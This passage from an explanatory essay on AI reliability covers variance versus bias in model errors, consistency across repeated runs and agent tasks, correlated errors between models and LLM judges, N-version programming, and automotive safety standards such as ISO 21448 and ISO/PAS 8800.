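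The other tasks were SWE-bench, in which models repair faults in real software, and a set of questions about safety-related attitudes, such as whether a model would accept changes to its goals. For SWE-bench, the researchers recorded which automated tests the repaired software passed in each run and used squared error instead. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. These were leading models when the research took place in the summer of 2025, but all the main developers have since released much stronger ones.

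### Longer reasoning and more varied errors

Models of this kind write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. Hägele and colleagues divided the questions into equal groups by the average length of this reasoning and calculated the variance share in each group. The share rose with length for all the models and tasks. For SWE-bench, they measured length in actions instead of words.

Questions that lead to long reasoning also tend to be harder, which could explain the pattern. To check this, the answers to each question were split at the median reasoning length. Accuracy was similar in the two halves, but the variance share was substantially higher in the half with longer reasoning.

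*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* accepts the correlation but proposes a different cause. A short chain of plausible reasoning may justify only one or two of the options, while a long chain can justify more. The correlation would then come from the questions and reveal little about the models.

When Hägele and colleagues raised the reasoning budget, the amount of reasoning a developer allows, accuracy improved and the variance share fell slightly for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. Allowing more reasoning therefore did not generally make the errors more erratic, which is a reason for caution about treating long reasoning as the cause of inconsistent answers. Unusually long reasoning on a question is better understood as a warning sign that another run might give a different answer.

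### Model size and the dispute over "incoherence"

The results on model size are mixed. Within the Qwen3 family, larger models were more accurate on both easy and hard MMLU questions. Their variance share fell with size on the easy questions but stayed level or rose noisily on the hardest. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that searches step by step for the lowest point of a mathematical function. The larger networks had less bias and less variance, but bias fell faster with size, so the variance share rose.

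Variance's share of the error can rise even as a model becomes less erratic. If bias falls from 6 to 1 and variance halves from 4 to 2, the share rises from 40% to 67%.

RobertM (2026) argues in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that the paper emphasised the wrong results, because in most of its experiments the variance share stayed the same or fell as models grew. For the Gemma 3 models, it fell in four of five groups of questions. A co-author of the paper replied in the comments that two of the three main settings show a clear rise, but one of these is the artificial search task and the other is a survey in which people ranked animals, organisations and AI models by intelligence and coherence. For language models answering real questions, the evidence shows no general trend. In a revised summary, Hägele and colleagues now describe the relationship as inconsistent.

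RobertM's other main objection concerns what the measure means. Hägele and colleagues asked whether advanced AI would fail by consistently pursuing a wrong goal or by acting inconsistently, and they took their results as evidence for inconsistency. RobertM points out that a model with a very small variance and a bias a thousand times smaller still would count as highly "incoherent" while hardly ever making a mistake, and that a broken model with one fixed output would count as perfectly coherent. Hägele and colleagues conceded that the word had confused readers and that they had overstated some of the implications, but they still consider the link between incoherence and task length very robust.

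The variance share reasonably describes the kind of error a model makes, but it must be reported alongside the amount of error. It also doesn't explain why a model errs. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the measure combines at least three mechanisms with different remedies.

A faulty answer key would also distort the split, because bias is measured against the key. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that, similarly, a model can meet its training objective perfectly and still be wrong if that objective differs from what the developers intended. An example is the network trained to ignore wheelchair users because its labels excluded them.

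### Combining several answers

Hägele and colleagues also tested whether averaging removes the scatter. They drew 320 answers from o4-mini for each GPQA question and averaged the probabilities in groups of up to 32. The variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, and the bias did not change.

The same happens with models X and Y. Averaging model X's two answers gives the correct option a probability of 0.5 and lowers the error from 1.20 to 0.69. Averaging model Y's answers does not change the error.

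A majority vote can even reduce accuracy. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question three times, and the most common answer wins. If each run is right with probability 0.8, the vote is right 90% of the time. If each run is right with probability 0.4, the vote is right only 35% of the time, because voting favours the answer the model gives most often, which in this case is the wrong one.

Averaging also requires that the attempts have no consequences until someone has combined them. A program can draft 32 answers and send only one, but if one of its attempts deletes a customer's database, combining the attempts afterward does not undo the deletion. Hägele and colleagues therefore consider the method impractical for many tasks that involve actions in the world.

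### Easy questions asked again and again

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on questions that most people can answer. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The test has 136 families of four prompts each. Each family has an original prompt and three variants that require the same skill but differ in details such as names or layout.

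Kelly and colleagues ran 18 models six times on each of the 544 prompts. They report two measures that start from the same results. The first, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. The second, pass^k, is the probability that all k are correct. If c of n recorded attempts were correct, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, then

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

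pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

For six recorded attempts and k = 4, the measures give very different impressions of the same prompt:

| Correct out of six | One attempt correct | At least one of four correct (pass@4) | All four correct (pass^4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 83% | 100% | 33% |
| 4 | 67% | 100% | 7% |
| 3 | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 17% | 67% | 0% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

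Kelly and colleagues' strictest measure requires a model to answer each of the four prompts in a family correctly on all four attempts. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try, but on average they got all 16 attempts right in 85.8% of families.

That drop is smaller than it would be if failures were independent. At 98% accuracy per attempt, the probability of 16 correct answers in a row would then be 0.98¹⁶, or about 72%. The third column below repeats this calculation with each model's own score.

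| Model | Correct on one try | All 16 correct, if failures were independent | All 16 correct, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 70% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 65% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 59% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 59% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 49% | 80.5% |

Even the lowest of the five measured results, 80.5%, is well above 72%, so the failures must cluster. Repeated failures on the same few prompts spoil far fewer families than the same number of failures scattered at random.

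### Where the failures cluster

GPT-6.2 Astra's errors are the most clustered. Its pass@4 is 97.9% and its pass^4 is 97.5%, so it consistently passes or consistently fails almost every prompt. These figures imply that it failed about 11 of the 544 prompts on all six attempts and that these prompts account for roughly nine-tenths of its errors, so repeating a failed prompt would seldom help.

Most other models had more scatter. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall from a perfect score of 16 out of 16 came from prompts that a model failed all six times, and the rest came from prompts that it sometimes got right.

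Gemini 4 Carbon's errors cluster mostly within single prompts, and failing one prompt only weakly predicts failure on its variants. If all 16 attempts in a family were independent, the model would get all of them right in 49% of families. The measured figure is 80.5%. Its pass^4 for single prompts, the share it gets right on all four attempts, is 93.8%, which already includes the tendency to fail the same prompt repeatedly. If the four prompts in a family were independent of each other, the model would get all 16 attempts right in 0.938⁴, or 77.4%, of families, which is close to the measured figure.

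This makes the triggering conditions hard to describe. "Counting objects in a picture" is too broad a description if the model succeeds on three such pictures and always fails on a fourth. The cause may be a detail, such as one mug partly hidden behind another. The errors would seem random to a user who asks a new counting question each day, even though the model gives nearly the same result whenever the same picture is repeated.

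Kelly and colleagues used another language model to label the causes of wrong answers, so the proportions are approximate. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. In 8%, the model solved the familiar version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise instead of responding to the changed detail, which is a recognisable systematic error. Smaller models also made apparent slips. In 42 of 132 failures on simple text procedures, the model produced the correct result in its working and then stated a different one.

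Models from several providers often fail the same prompts. In one family of four prompts about spatial relationships, 15 of the 18 models failed the same prompt. That prompt accounted for 78 failed attempts, and the other three accounted for 11 in total.

### What extra reasoning corrects

Kelly and colleagues also ran the models with less reasoning. Comparing pass@4 with pass^4 shows which errors the extra reasoning removed.

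| Model | Reasoning effort | At least one of four correct | All four correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Low | 97.9% | 90.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Very high | 97.9% | 97.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Low | 86.4% | 71.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Maximum | 94.5% | 89.2% |

For GPT-6.2 Astra, more reasoning removed nearly all the scattered failures but left the persistent ones. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, it also led to correct answers on many prompts that the model otherwise failed nearly every time. More reasoning can therefore correct some systematic errors, but it did not do so for every model.

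The benefit of higher reasoning effort also depends on the task. When effort was raised from low to high, the share of questions that Gemini 4 Carbon answered correctly all 16 times rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and procedural tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual tasks. A model can recheck a calculation by writing it out, but longer reasoning probably helps little if the model has misread the picture.

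### Limits of the exam

The scores do not measure how often these models fail on everyday questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original prompt only if at least one of five earlier models had failed it in four attempts, and they selected the variants in a similar way. A random sample of equally simple questions would probably produce fewer failures. Those failures might also be less clustered, because prompts that models have already failed are more likely to be persistently difficult.

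People also get some of these questions wrong. A family stayed in the test only if at least three of four people solved its original prompt, and individual accuracy on the remaining original prompts was 90.8%. If human mistakes were independent at that rate, a person would answer 16 such questions without a mistake only about 21% of the time. Nobody tested people on repeated attempts or on the variants, so there are no human results to compare with the 16-out-of-16 scores.

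A wrong reference answer would look like a systematic error, because a model that answered correctly would be marked wrong every time. One of Google's models graded the answers, and a later check with an Anthropic model flagged 3% of those graded wrong as possibly correct or defensible. That share is small, but it could matter for GPT-6.2 Astra, which persistently failed only about 11 prompts.

Six attempts are also too few to show that a model is reliable on a prompt. If it succeeds all six times, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is still 39%. The combined results over hundreds of prompts are much more informative than the result for any one of them.

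### Consistency on longer tasks

Rabanser and colleagues tested agents, programs in which a language model takes a series of actions, such as searching the web or changing a flight booking. They wanted a measure of consistency that does not simply reward accuracy. If an agent succeeds on a task with probability p, its outcome consistency is

(2p − 1)²

This equals 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The score for a test is the average over its tasks.

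Two agents with 60% accuracy can therefore have very different consistency scores. An agent that always completes the same 60 tasks out of 100 and fails the other 40 scores 1, while one that completes each task with probability 0.6 scores 0.04. Rabanser and colleagues regard the first as easier to manage, because its developers can find the 40 tasks and either fix them or keep the agent away from them. This is true if the tasks have something recognisable in common and failing them in the meantime does little harm. Otherwise, a high score may only mean that retrying a failed task won't help.

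The paper estimates p from five runs per task, which makes agents look more consistent than they are. An agent that succeeds exactly half the time should score 0, but in five runs it will often succeed four times or only once by chance, and its average score would be 0.2. An earlier preprint contained a mistake in this calculation, so anyone comparing published figures should use the revised version.

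Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web and working with files. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, and they used only 26 of its 50 tasks because an earlier review had found errors in the rest. They set the temperature to zero wherever the model allowed it, so they expect that agents could be less consistent at higher temperatures.

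Outcome consistency was low for all the models. Accuracy rose steadily over the two years of releases, but overall reliability improved only slightly. The reliability score combines consistency with performance under changed conditions and the agents' ability to predict their own success. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways to attempt a task. Agents tended to take similar kinds of action in each run, but in a different order.

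On GAIA, consistency usually rose or fell steadily with task difficulty, although one might expect it to be lowest on tasks of medium difficulty, where success and failure are about equally likely. Some models were more consistent on the harder tasks, probably because they kept failing them.

GPT-6.2 Astra's results on single questions may be more stable partly because the model is newer, but longer tasks also leave more room for random errors. Suppose a task has 20 steps, and an agent gets each one right with probability 0.97 but cannot recover from a mistake. It will complete the task 54% of the time, with a consistency close to 0. This accumulation of random errors would also fit Hägele and colleagues' finding that the variance share rises with the number of actions.

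Rabanser and colleagues also reworded the instructions without changing their meaning. Some models lost much more accuracy than others, especially on GAIA. An agent that gives the same result every time it runs with one wording may therefore still fail when a customer phrases the request differently.

### Choosing a measure and a number of runs

The right measure depends on what happens to a wrong answer. A programmer who can test ten suggested repairs and keep one that works benefits from a high pass@10. An agent that issues refunds without supervision has to be right every time, so pass^k is more relevant. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, recommend reporting all-of-k results because average accuracy does not show how dependably a system performs over repeated use.

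Repeating questions leaves fewer runs for new ones. If developers can make 3,000 runs and want only the average accuracy, they should ask 3,000 different questions once each. To also learn whether the errors are random or systematic, they can ask 1,500 questions twice each. Suppose 2% of the answers are wrong. If failures are independent, the model should fail fewer than one question both times on average. If the model always fails the same questions, it should fail about 30 both times. Two runs per question are enough to detect strong clustering of failures, and the developers can then use further runs on the questions that failed.

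## Different models that make the same mistakes

Asking one language model the same question many times removes only the errors that vary between runs. To catch the rest, engineers often add different components, such as a second and third model, and combine their outputs by voting. This helps less when the components err on the same inputs.

Suppose three components each answer 10% of yes-or-no questions wrongly. The majority is wrong if at least two of them are. If their errors are independent, a particular two are wrong and the third right with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9. There are three such pairs, and all three components can also be wrong together, so the majority errs with probability

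3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.027 + 0.001 = 0.028

If three components each err on 10% of inputs, and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong on 2.8% of inputs. If they always err on the same inputs, the majority is wrong on 10%, the same as a single component. The majority can also be wrong more often than a single component. For example, if each pair of components fails together on a separate 5% of inputs, each component still errs on 10%, but the majority is wrong on 15%.

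Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several supposedly independent components fail together for the same reason. Even a few such failures matter if the components are otherwise reliable. If three components each err once in 1,000 inputs and their errors are independent, their majority vote will be wrong about 3 times in a million. If a tenth of each component's errors instead come from a cause all three share, the vote will be wrong about 102 times in a million, with 100 of those due to the shared cause.

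### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Copies of a program contain the same mistakes, so supporters of "N-version programming" proposed that separate teams write several programs for the same task. In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had reason to doubt it, since even redundant hardware had failed together when one vibration affected all three redundant parts of an aircraft system and caused a crash.

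Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. After every program had passed 200 random tests, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million more and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program. Six programs never failed, and the average program failed about 700 times.

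From the individual failure rates, one can calculate how often two or more programs should fail on the same test:

P(two or more fail) = 1 − P(none fails) − P(exactly one fails)

If failures were independent, two or more programs would fail together on about 126 of the million tests, with a standard deviation of about 11. They failed together on 1,255, about 100 standard deviations above the expected number. On two tests, eight programs failed.

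About half the faults involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact mathematics but not at a computer's limited precision. More than one programmer overlooked a possible arrangement of points when checking whether three points lie on a line. The programs that failed together came from both universities, so a shared teacher cannot explain all the shared faults. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder and lead different people to the same mistake.

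### The dispute and a repetition with AI

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three of his former students objected that the programming process had been too casual, the testing inadequate and the task too small. They also cited their own experiment with six programs, in which identical faults were rare.

Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that a vote compares outputs, so the important measure is how often programs fail on the same input. The six-program study had not reported this, and even unrelated faults can cause such failures. Their best evidence was a later experiment led by NASA, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, in which one of the critics had taken part. It tested 20 programs, and its results were also inconsistent with independent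 failures.

In Knight and Leveson's data, voting reduced the average failure rate from about 700 in a million to about 40, and they never claimed that it was useless. If the failures had been independent, voting would have reduced the rate to about 1 in a million.

Whether failures are independent matters most when the target failure rate is extremely low. Suppose two programs each fail once in 100,000 hours of flight. If their failures were independent, both would fail in the same hour once in 10 billion hours, which meets a target of one in a billion. If they share one failure in a thousand, the joint failure rate is ten times the target. By the rule of three, ruling out a rate that high would take 300 million hours of testing without a joint failure, and showing that the programs meet the target would take 3 billion. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification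 of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify the assumption of independence at such levels.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the 1986 experiment with AI-written programs. They combined five coding tools, 23 language models and three programming languages, and 48 programs passed the initial tests.

| | Knight and Leveson, 27 programs | Ron and colleagues, 48 programs |
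|---|---|---|
| Tests on which two or more programs failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Expected number if failures were independent | about 126 | 115 |
| Average failures of one program in a million tests | about 700 | 387 |
| Average failures of three programs that vote | about 40 | 131 |

One of the 48 programs accounted for more than half of all the failures, and much of the improvement in the average came from outvoting it. More than two-thirds of the possible groups of three never failed. The groups that did fail had about 416 failures each, roughly as many as a typical faulty program, so voting hardly helped when two members shared a fault. The most common fault was again geometrical. To find the smallest circle around three points, many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger.

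### Language models that choose the same wrong answer

Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) excludes this agreement by considering only the questions that both models answered wrongly and counting how often the two models chose the same wrong option.

The data came from two public leaderboards of multiple-choice results. Helm covered 71 models and 14,042 questions, each with three wrong options. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, where most questions have ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

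Kim and colleagues then used regression to estimate how the agreement rate depends on the characteristics of a pair. On Helm, a simplified version of the result is

agreement = 0.602 + 0.022 × (same company) + 0.055a + 0.054b + 0.026ab

where "same company" is 1 or 0, and a and b are the two models' accuracies, measured in standard deviations from the average. Two models from different companies that are both one standard deviation above average have a predicted agreement of about 74%. For two that are equally far below average, it is 52%. Choosing models from different companies lowers the prediction by only 2 percentage points. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, company and network design mattered more and accuracy less.

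Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, propose a measure that also uses the probability a model gives to each option. It is

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The observed agreement is the probability that the two models would pick the same option if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. The expected agreement is what that probability would be if the models were independent and spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. Two models that are each 80% accurate on questions with four options should agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2²/3, or about 0.65. If they actually agree with probability 0.75, their similarity is about 0.28. A similarity of 0 means no more agreement than expected, and 1 means complete agreement.

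Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes.

### Judges that share the errors they check

Developers often use one language model to judge another's answers. Suppose the judge marks an answer correct if it matches the judge's own. On 100 questions, the judge is wrong on 20, the other model is wrong on 40, and both are wrong on 15, so both are right on 55. If they give the same wrong answer on 9 of the 15, the judge accepts 64 answers, although the other model got only 60 right. The judge also rejects the other model's 5 right answers to questions the judge got wrong. If the models had given the same wrong answer on only 5 of the 15, the wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected answers would have cancelled out, and the score would have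 been correct at 60.

The same judge underrates a model that is better than itself. If the better model gets 10 questions wrong, and the judge also gets 5 of those wrong and gives the same wrong answer on 3 of the 5, the judge accepts 78 of the model's answers, although 90 are right. Kim and colleagues found both effects on the leaderboards. The inflation was larger for models from the judge's own company.

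Goel and colleagues had nine language models judge other models' free-text answers without an answer key. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from a smaller model in its own family as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, Llama had scored 51% and the smaller model 41%. All nine judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy. This is a correlation, since nobody knows how to make a model less similar to a judge without also changing its abilities.

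Adding more judges helps less than one might expect. If k judges make errors with an average correlation of φ, a standard formula for the equivalent number of independent judges is

k / [1 + (k − 1) × φ]

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.39 among nine language models, which makes them equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones. On 5.1% of the items, all nine models were wrong.

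### The same cause on the same picture

Models can also fail for the same reason without giving the same answer. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu et al., 2026) tests models on what a picture or video implies but does not show, such as whether a car would fit between two parked ones. People solved 93.1% of the 522 tasks, and the best model, GPT-6 Astra, solved 53.6%.

Guo and colleagues sorted 8,573 failures by 24 models into eleven causes, such as overlooking a decisive detail or misjudging size. On tasks that at least five models failed, a median of 80% of the failures had the same cause. About 16 models failed each task on average, so 80% would typically be 13 models.

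The type of task partly explains this. In tasks about whether something is physically possible, 62% of failures came from misjudging size or fit, so models that fail such a task will often fail for that same reason. Still, a developer who replaces one of these models with another should expect many of the same mistakes.

### Hard, tempting or flawed questions

Models may fail together because some questions are harder than others. Suppose half the questions are easy and two models never miss them, while each misses 40% of the hard half, independently of the other. Each model is wrong on 20% of all questions, and both are wrong on 8%, twice the 4% obtained by multiplying their overall error rates. The difference arises only because the same questions are hard for both models.

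In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) made this objection to both studies of agreement. One of the three also co-wrote *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. When they allowed for the difficulty of each question and the appeal of each wrong option, most of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

But they had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. If all the models share a blind spot, the questions in it look hard, and correcting for difficulty removes the effect it should reveal. When Jo and colleagues used only OpenAI's models, the correlation between them almost vanished. It reappeared as they added models from other companies. They conclude that the data cannot show which explanation is right.

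Shared errors weaken a majority vote whatever their cause. With three models like those in the example, the majority is wrong on 17.6% of questions, which is hardly better than the 20% of a single model. If the errors were independent, the majority would be wrong on 10.4%. The cause does matter when choosing a remedy, because a different model helps if the blind spot comes from shared training but may not if the question is hard for every model.

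Some apparent errors that models share are mistakes in the answer key. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land, 2026) used the pattern of models' answers to flag suspicious questions. Of these, 81% had a wrong or debatable key, compared with 3% of the rest. In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026), three models that interpret images unanimously contradicted the key on 8.9% of the questions in one test, not counting unreadable answers. People would have to check those questions to find out how many of the keys are wrong.

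Flawed answer keys could also make accurate models look more alike than they are. Suppose two models are both marked wrong on 20 questions, and on 5 of these they gave the right answer but the key is wrong. They agree on all 5 and, by chance, on a third of the other 15, so they agree on 50% of the 20. A more accurate pair is marked wrong on only 10 questions, including the same 5. This pair agrees on 67%, even though its real errors still match only by chance.

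In other cases, the models tend to answer in the same way. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that four models from different families were all wrong on 6 of 198 difficult science questions and on none of 530 mathematics questions. In one chemistry question, all four gave an energy per mole, while the answer key gave the same quantity per gram. Whether this counts as a mistake depends on how clearly the question specified the unit.

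Flawed answer keys are unlikely to explain all the shared errors. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) found correlated errors on datasets that include claims as simple as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two". The link between accuracy and shared errors is less certain. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested programs written by twelve models for 224 problems. The stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models, which is the opposite of the multiple-choice result.

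### What a second model still adds

Nogueira and colleagues also measured the benefit of voting. A single program was fully correct 88% of the time, compared with 91% for a vote among five. This gain was 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have brought. When all five programs came from the same model, that share fell to 24%.

Gorbett and colleagues explain why changing the model family may achieve little. If two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

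share of false claims both accept = p₁p₂ + ρ × √[p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)]

If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both accept 9.8% of false claims. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%, while halving both error rates instead reduces it to 4.2%. These correlations are the averages for pairs from the same family (0.36) and from different families (0.26) when the models' judgements are read from their internal activity. The measured benefit of using different families was smaller, with both models accepting 8.9% of false claims, compared with 9.8% for the same family. With another way of reading the activity, pairs from different families did slightly worse than pairs from the same family.

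A second model may be more useful for signalling a possible error than for deciding which model is right. In the Airbus A310, two separately written programs controlled flaps on the wings, and the system disconnected if their results differed too much, because the aircraft could fly and land safely without that system. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett, 2026) proposes a similar check for language models, in which a second model reads the first model's answer and the system measures how improbable the words are according to the second model. This can expose some errors about which the first model is confident, but not errors that are probable according to both models.

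### When a different sensor or method helps more

Some errors occur because the input lacks the necessary information. Guo and colleagues gave models software tools for examining pictures more closely. Errors from overlooked details fell from 154 to 110, but errors in which a model mistook objects that overlap in the picture for objects aligned in space fell only from 102 to 101. A second model given the same flat picture has the same problem, while a lidar measures the distance directly.

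A less accurate component can be the better addition if its errors have different causes. For example, a camera network might miss 10 of 1,000 pedestrians at night, 8 of them because the picture is too dark. A second network that uses the same pictures may find the other 2 but will probably miss the same 8. A lidar supplies its own light. Even if it misses 20 of the 1,000, it will miss only about 0.2 of the camera's 10 on average, provided that its misses have unrelated causes. That condition needs checking, because heavy rain can affect both sensors, and both may have difficulty detecting very dark clothing.

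Different sensors do not help if the mistake lies in something they share. If the training labels exclude wheelchair users, a lidar network trained on those labels will learn to ignore wheelchair users too. The Uber test car that hit a pedestrian in Tempe had radar, cameras and lidar, but it used a single set of rules to predict the pedestrian's path. The car's built-in Volvo emergency braking did not use those rules and might have prevented the crash, but it was off whenever Uber's system was driving.

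Another way to check a language model is to look for contradictions in what it accepts. Gorbett and colleagues presented models with pairs of opposite claims, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, and this can be seen without an answer key. The method exposed between 30% and 78% of the false claims that two models had both accepted in their written answers. The rest went undetected because at least one of the models had accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, which is consistent. For arithmetic, a calculator would catch those as well.

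Engineers can count a combination's joint failures on labelled cases before relying on it. If two detectors each miss 1% of 10,000 pedestrians and their errors are independent, they should miss the same person about once. If they miss the same 30 people, the second detector still finds 70 of the 100 people the first one missed, but the combination fails 30 times as often as it would with independent errors. The engineers can then look at what those 30 people have in common and use that to choose the next component.

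## What safety standards require beyond a pass rate

A manufacturer that has measured its detectors' failures still has to decide whether the car is safe enough to sell. To support this decision, road vehicle standards call for an assurance argument, which links a claim of safety to its supporting evidence and assumptions. Test scores are part of that evidence but cannot replace the argument.

### Known and unknown scenarios

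ISO 21448, the standard for hazards that arise although nothing has broken, sorts scenarios by whether developers know about them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour. For a car that has to recognise stop signs, examples might be:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A clean sign in daylight, which the network recognises | A snow-covered sign, which the network missed in tests |
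| Unknown | A new type of stop sign that the network happens to mistake for a familiar one | A new type of stop sign that the network ignores |

Developers try to shrink both hazardous groups. To deal with snow, they could collect more images, add a map of stop signs or keep the car off snowy roads. But they can't address the new sign until they discover it. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023), a paper from the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS, describes the goal as knowing as many triggering conditions as possible, so that few remain unknown.

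Some scenarios will remain unknown, and Abrecht and colleagues point out that ISO 21448 requires manufacturers to validate that the remaining risk from them is acceptable. Manufacturers must also monitor cars on the road to check their risk estimate and find new hazards.

### Acceptance criteria and validation targets

*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan et al., 2026), a paper from the chipmaker Qualcomm, lists four principles for deciding what risk is acceptable. A new system should be at least as safe overall as the one it replaces, its benefits should outweigh any new risks, its risk should be as low as reasonably practicable, or it should add very little to people's existing risk of death.

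A system can meet one criterion for acceptable risk and fail another. For example, Waymo's crash record is good evidence that the benefits of its cars outweigh the new risks. But if a cheap software change can keep the cars from passing stopped school buses, the risk is not yet as low as reasonably practicable.

An acceptance criterion sets the tolerable risk, and a validation target is a measurable result that helps show the system meets that criterion. Abbaspour and colleagues give the example of at most one undesired event per million kilometres. By the rule of three, 3 million kilometres without an event would support that limit at 95% confidence, but only as an average across all conditions. Developers therefore also set targets for separate classes of scenario.

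Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, a guide published by the British standards body BSI, derives targets for a stop-sign detector. The developers start with the tolerable number of missed signs per 1,000 miles and divide it by the number of signs the car will meet. This gives the tolerable probability of missing any one sign. They then consider the camera's frame rate, the braking distance and how many detections the driving software needs. The resulting requirements are:

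- The detector must find stop signs on the car's route in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres.
- Where there is no stop sign, it must correctly report none in more than 99% of frames.
- It must place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

If the 95% is an average over all signs, a network that always finds 19 signs out of 20 and never finds the twentieth would meet the first requirement. A car with this network that passes 200 stop signs in 1,000 miles would miss 10. Applying the 95% to each sign separately would rule out this network. At ten frames a second, the limit on false detections allows almost one false sign every ten seconds, so the driving software has to ignore isolated detections.

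### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds

*Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) supplements the existing standards for vehicles that use AI. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue before a full international standard is ready. It covers risks from "output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors". Wrong outputs caused by a network's limitations have their own category, so engineers can deal with them without first agreeing whether they are random or systematic.

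Hawkins lists many of the standard's requirements. Developers must trace each AI safety requirement to a requirement for the wider system, an assumption, a critical scenario or a possible cause of failure. They must analyse how gaps in their data could make the AI unsafe, and they must tell the engineers responsible for the rest of the vehicle where the AI does not meet its requirements. According to Abbaspour and colleagues, a modified AI system needs new approval before it returns to operation. Retraining can change a network's weak spots without changing its score.

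Collecting enough data is difficult even for stop signs. In Hawkins' example, the developers need images for every viable combination of four levels of rain, four of fog, four of glare, three of lighting, three of obstruction and three of damage to the sign, which is up to 1,728 combinations. They have about 52,000 images across 43 classes of sign. That is roughly 1,200 per class, or less than one per combination. Some combinations may not occur in practice. The developers fill gaps by adding artificial rain, fog and glare to images, so the evidence for rare combinations will depend partly on how realistic these effects are.

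People who did not develop the detector then test it on separate data. They add haze until the network no longer meets its performance requirement, a mean average precision of 0.9. This score combines missed signs, false signs and errors in position. The chosen network meets the requirement up to a haze level of 0.5. Knowing this limit is more useful than a single pass mark because the car can slow down or hand over control in thicker fog. But engineers still have to establish what thickness of real fog corresponds to a haze level of 0.5.

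ISO plans to revise the specification. In March 2026, it dropped a proposed addition, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence — Part 2*. On October 7, it registered two projects for full international standards instead. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* will define terms, and Part 2 will set general requirements for all kinds of AI. Later parts can cover particular methods, such as machine learning. The new scope replaces the three categories of error with the single term "AI errors".

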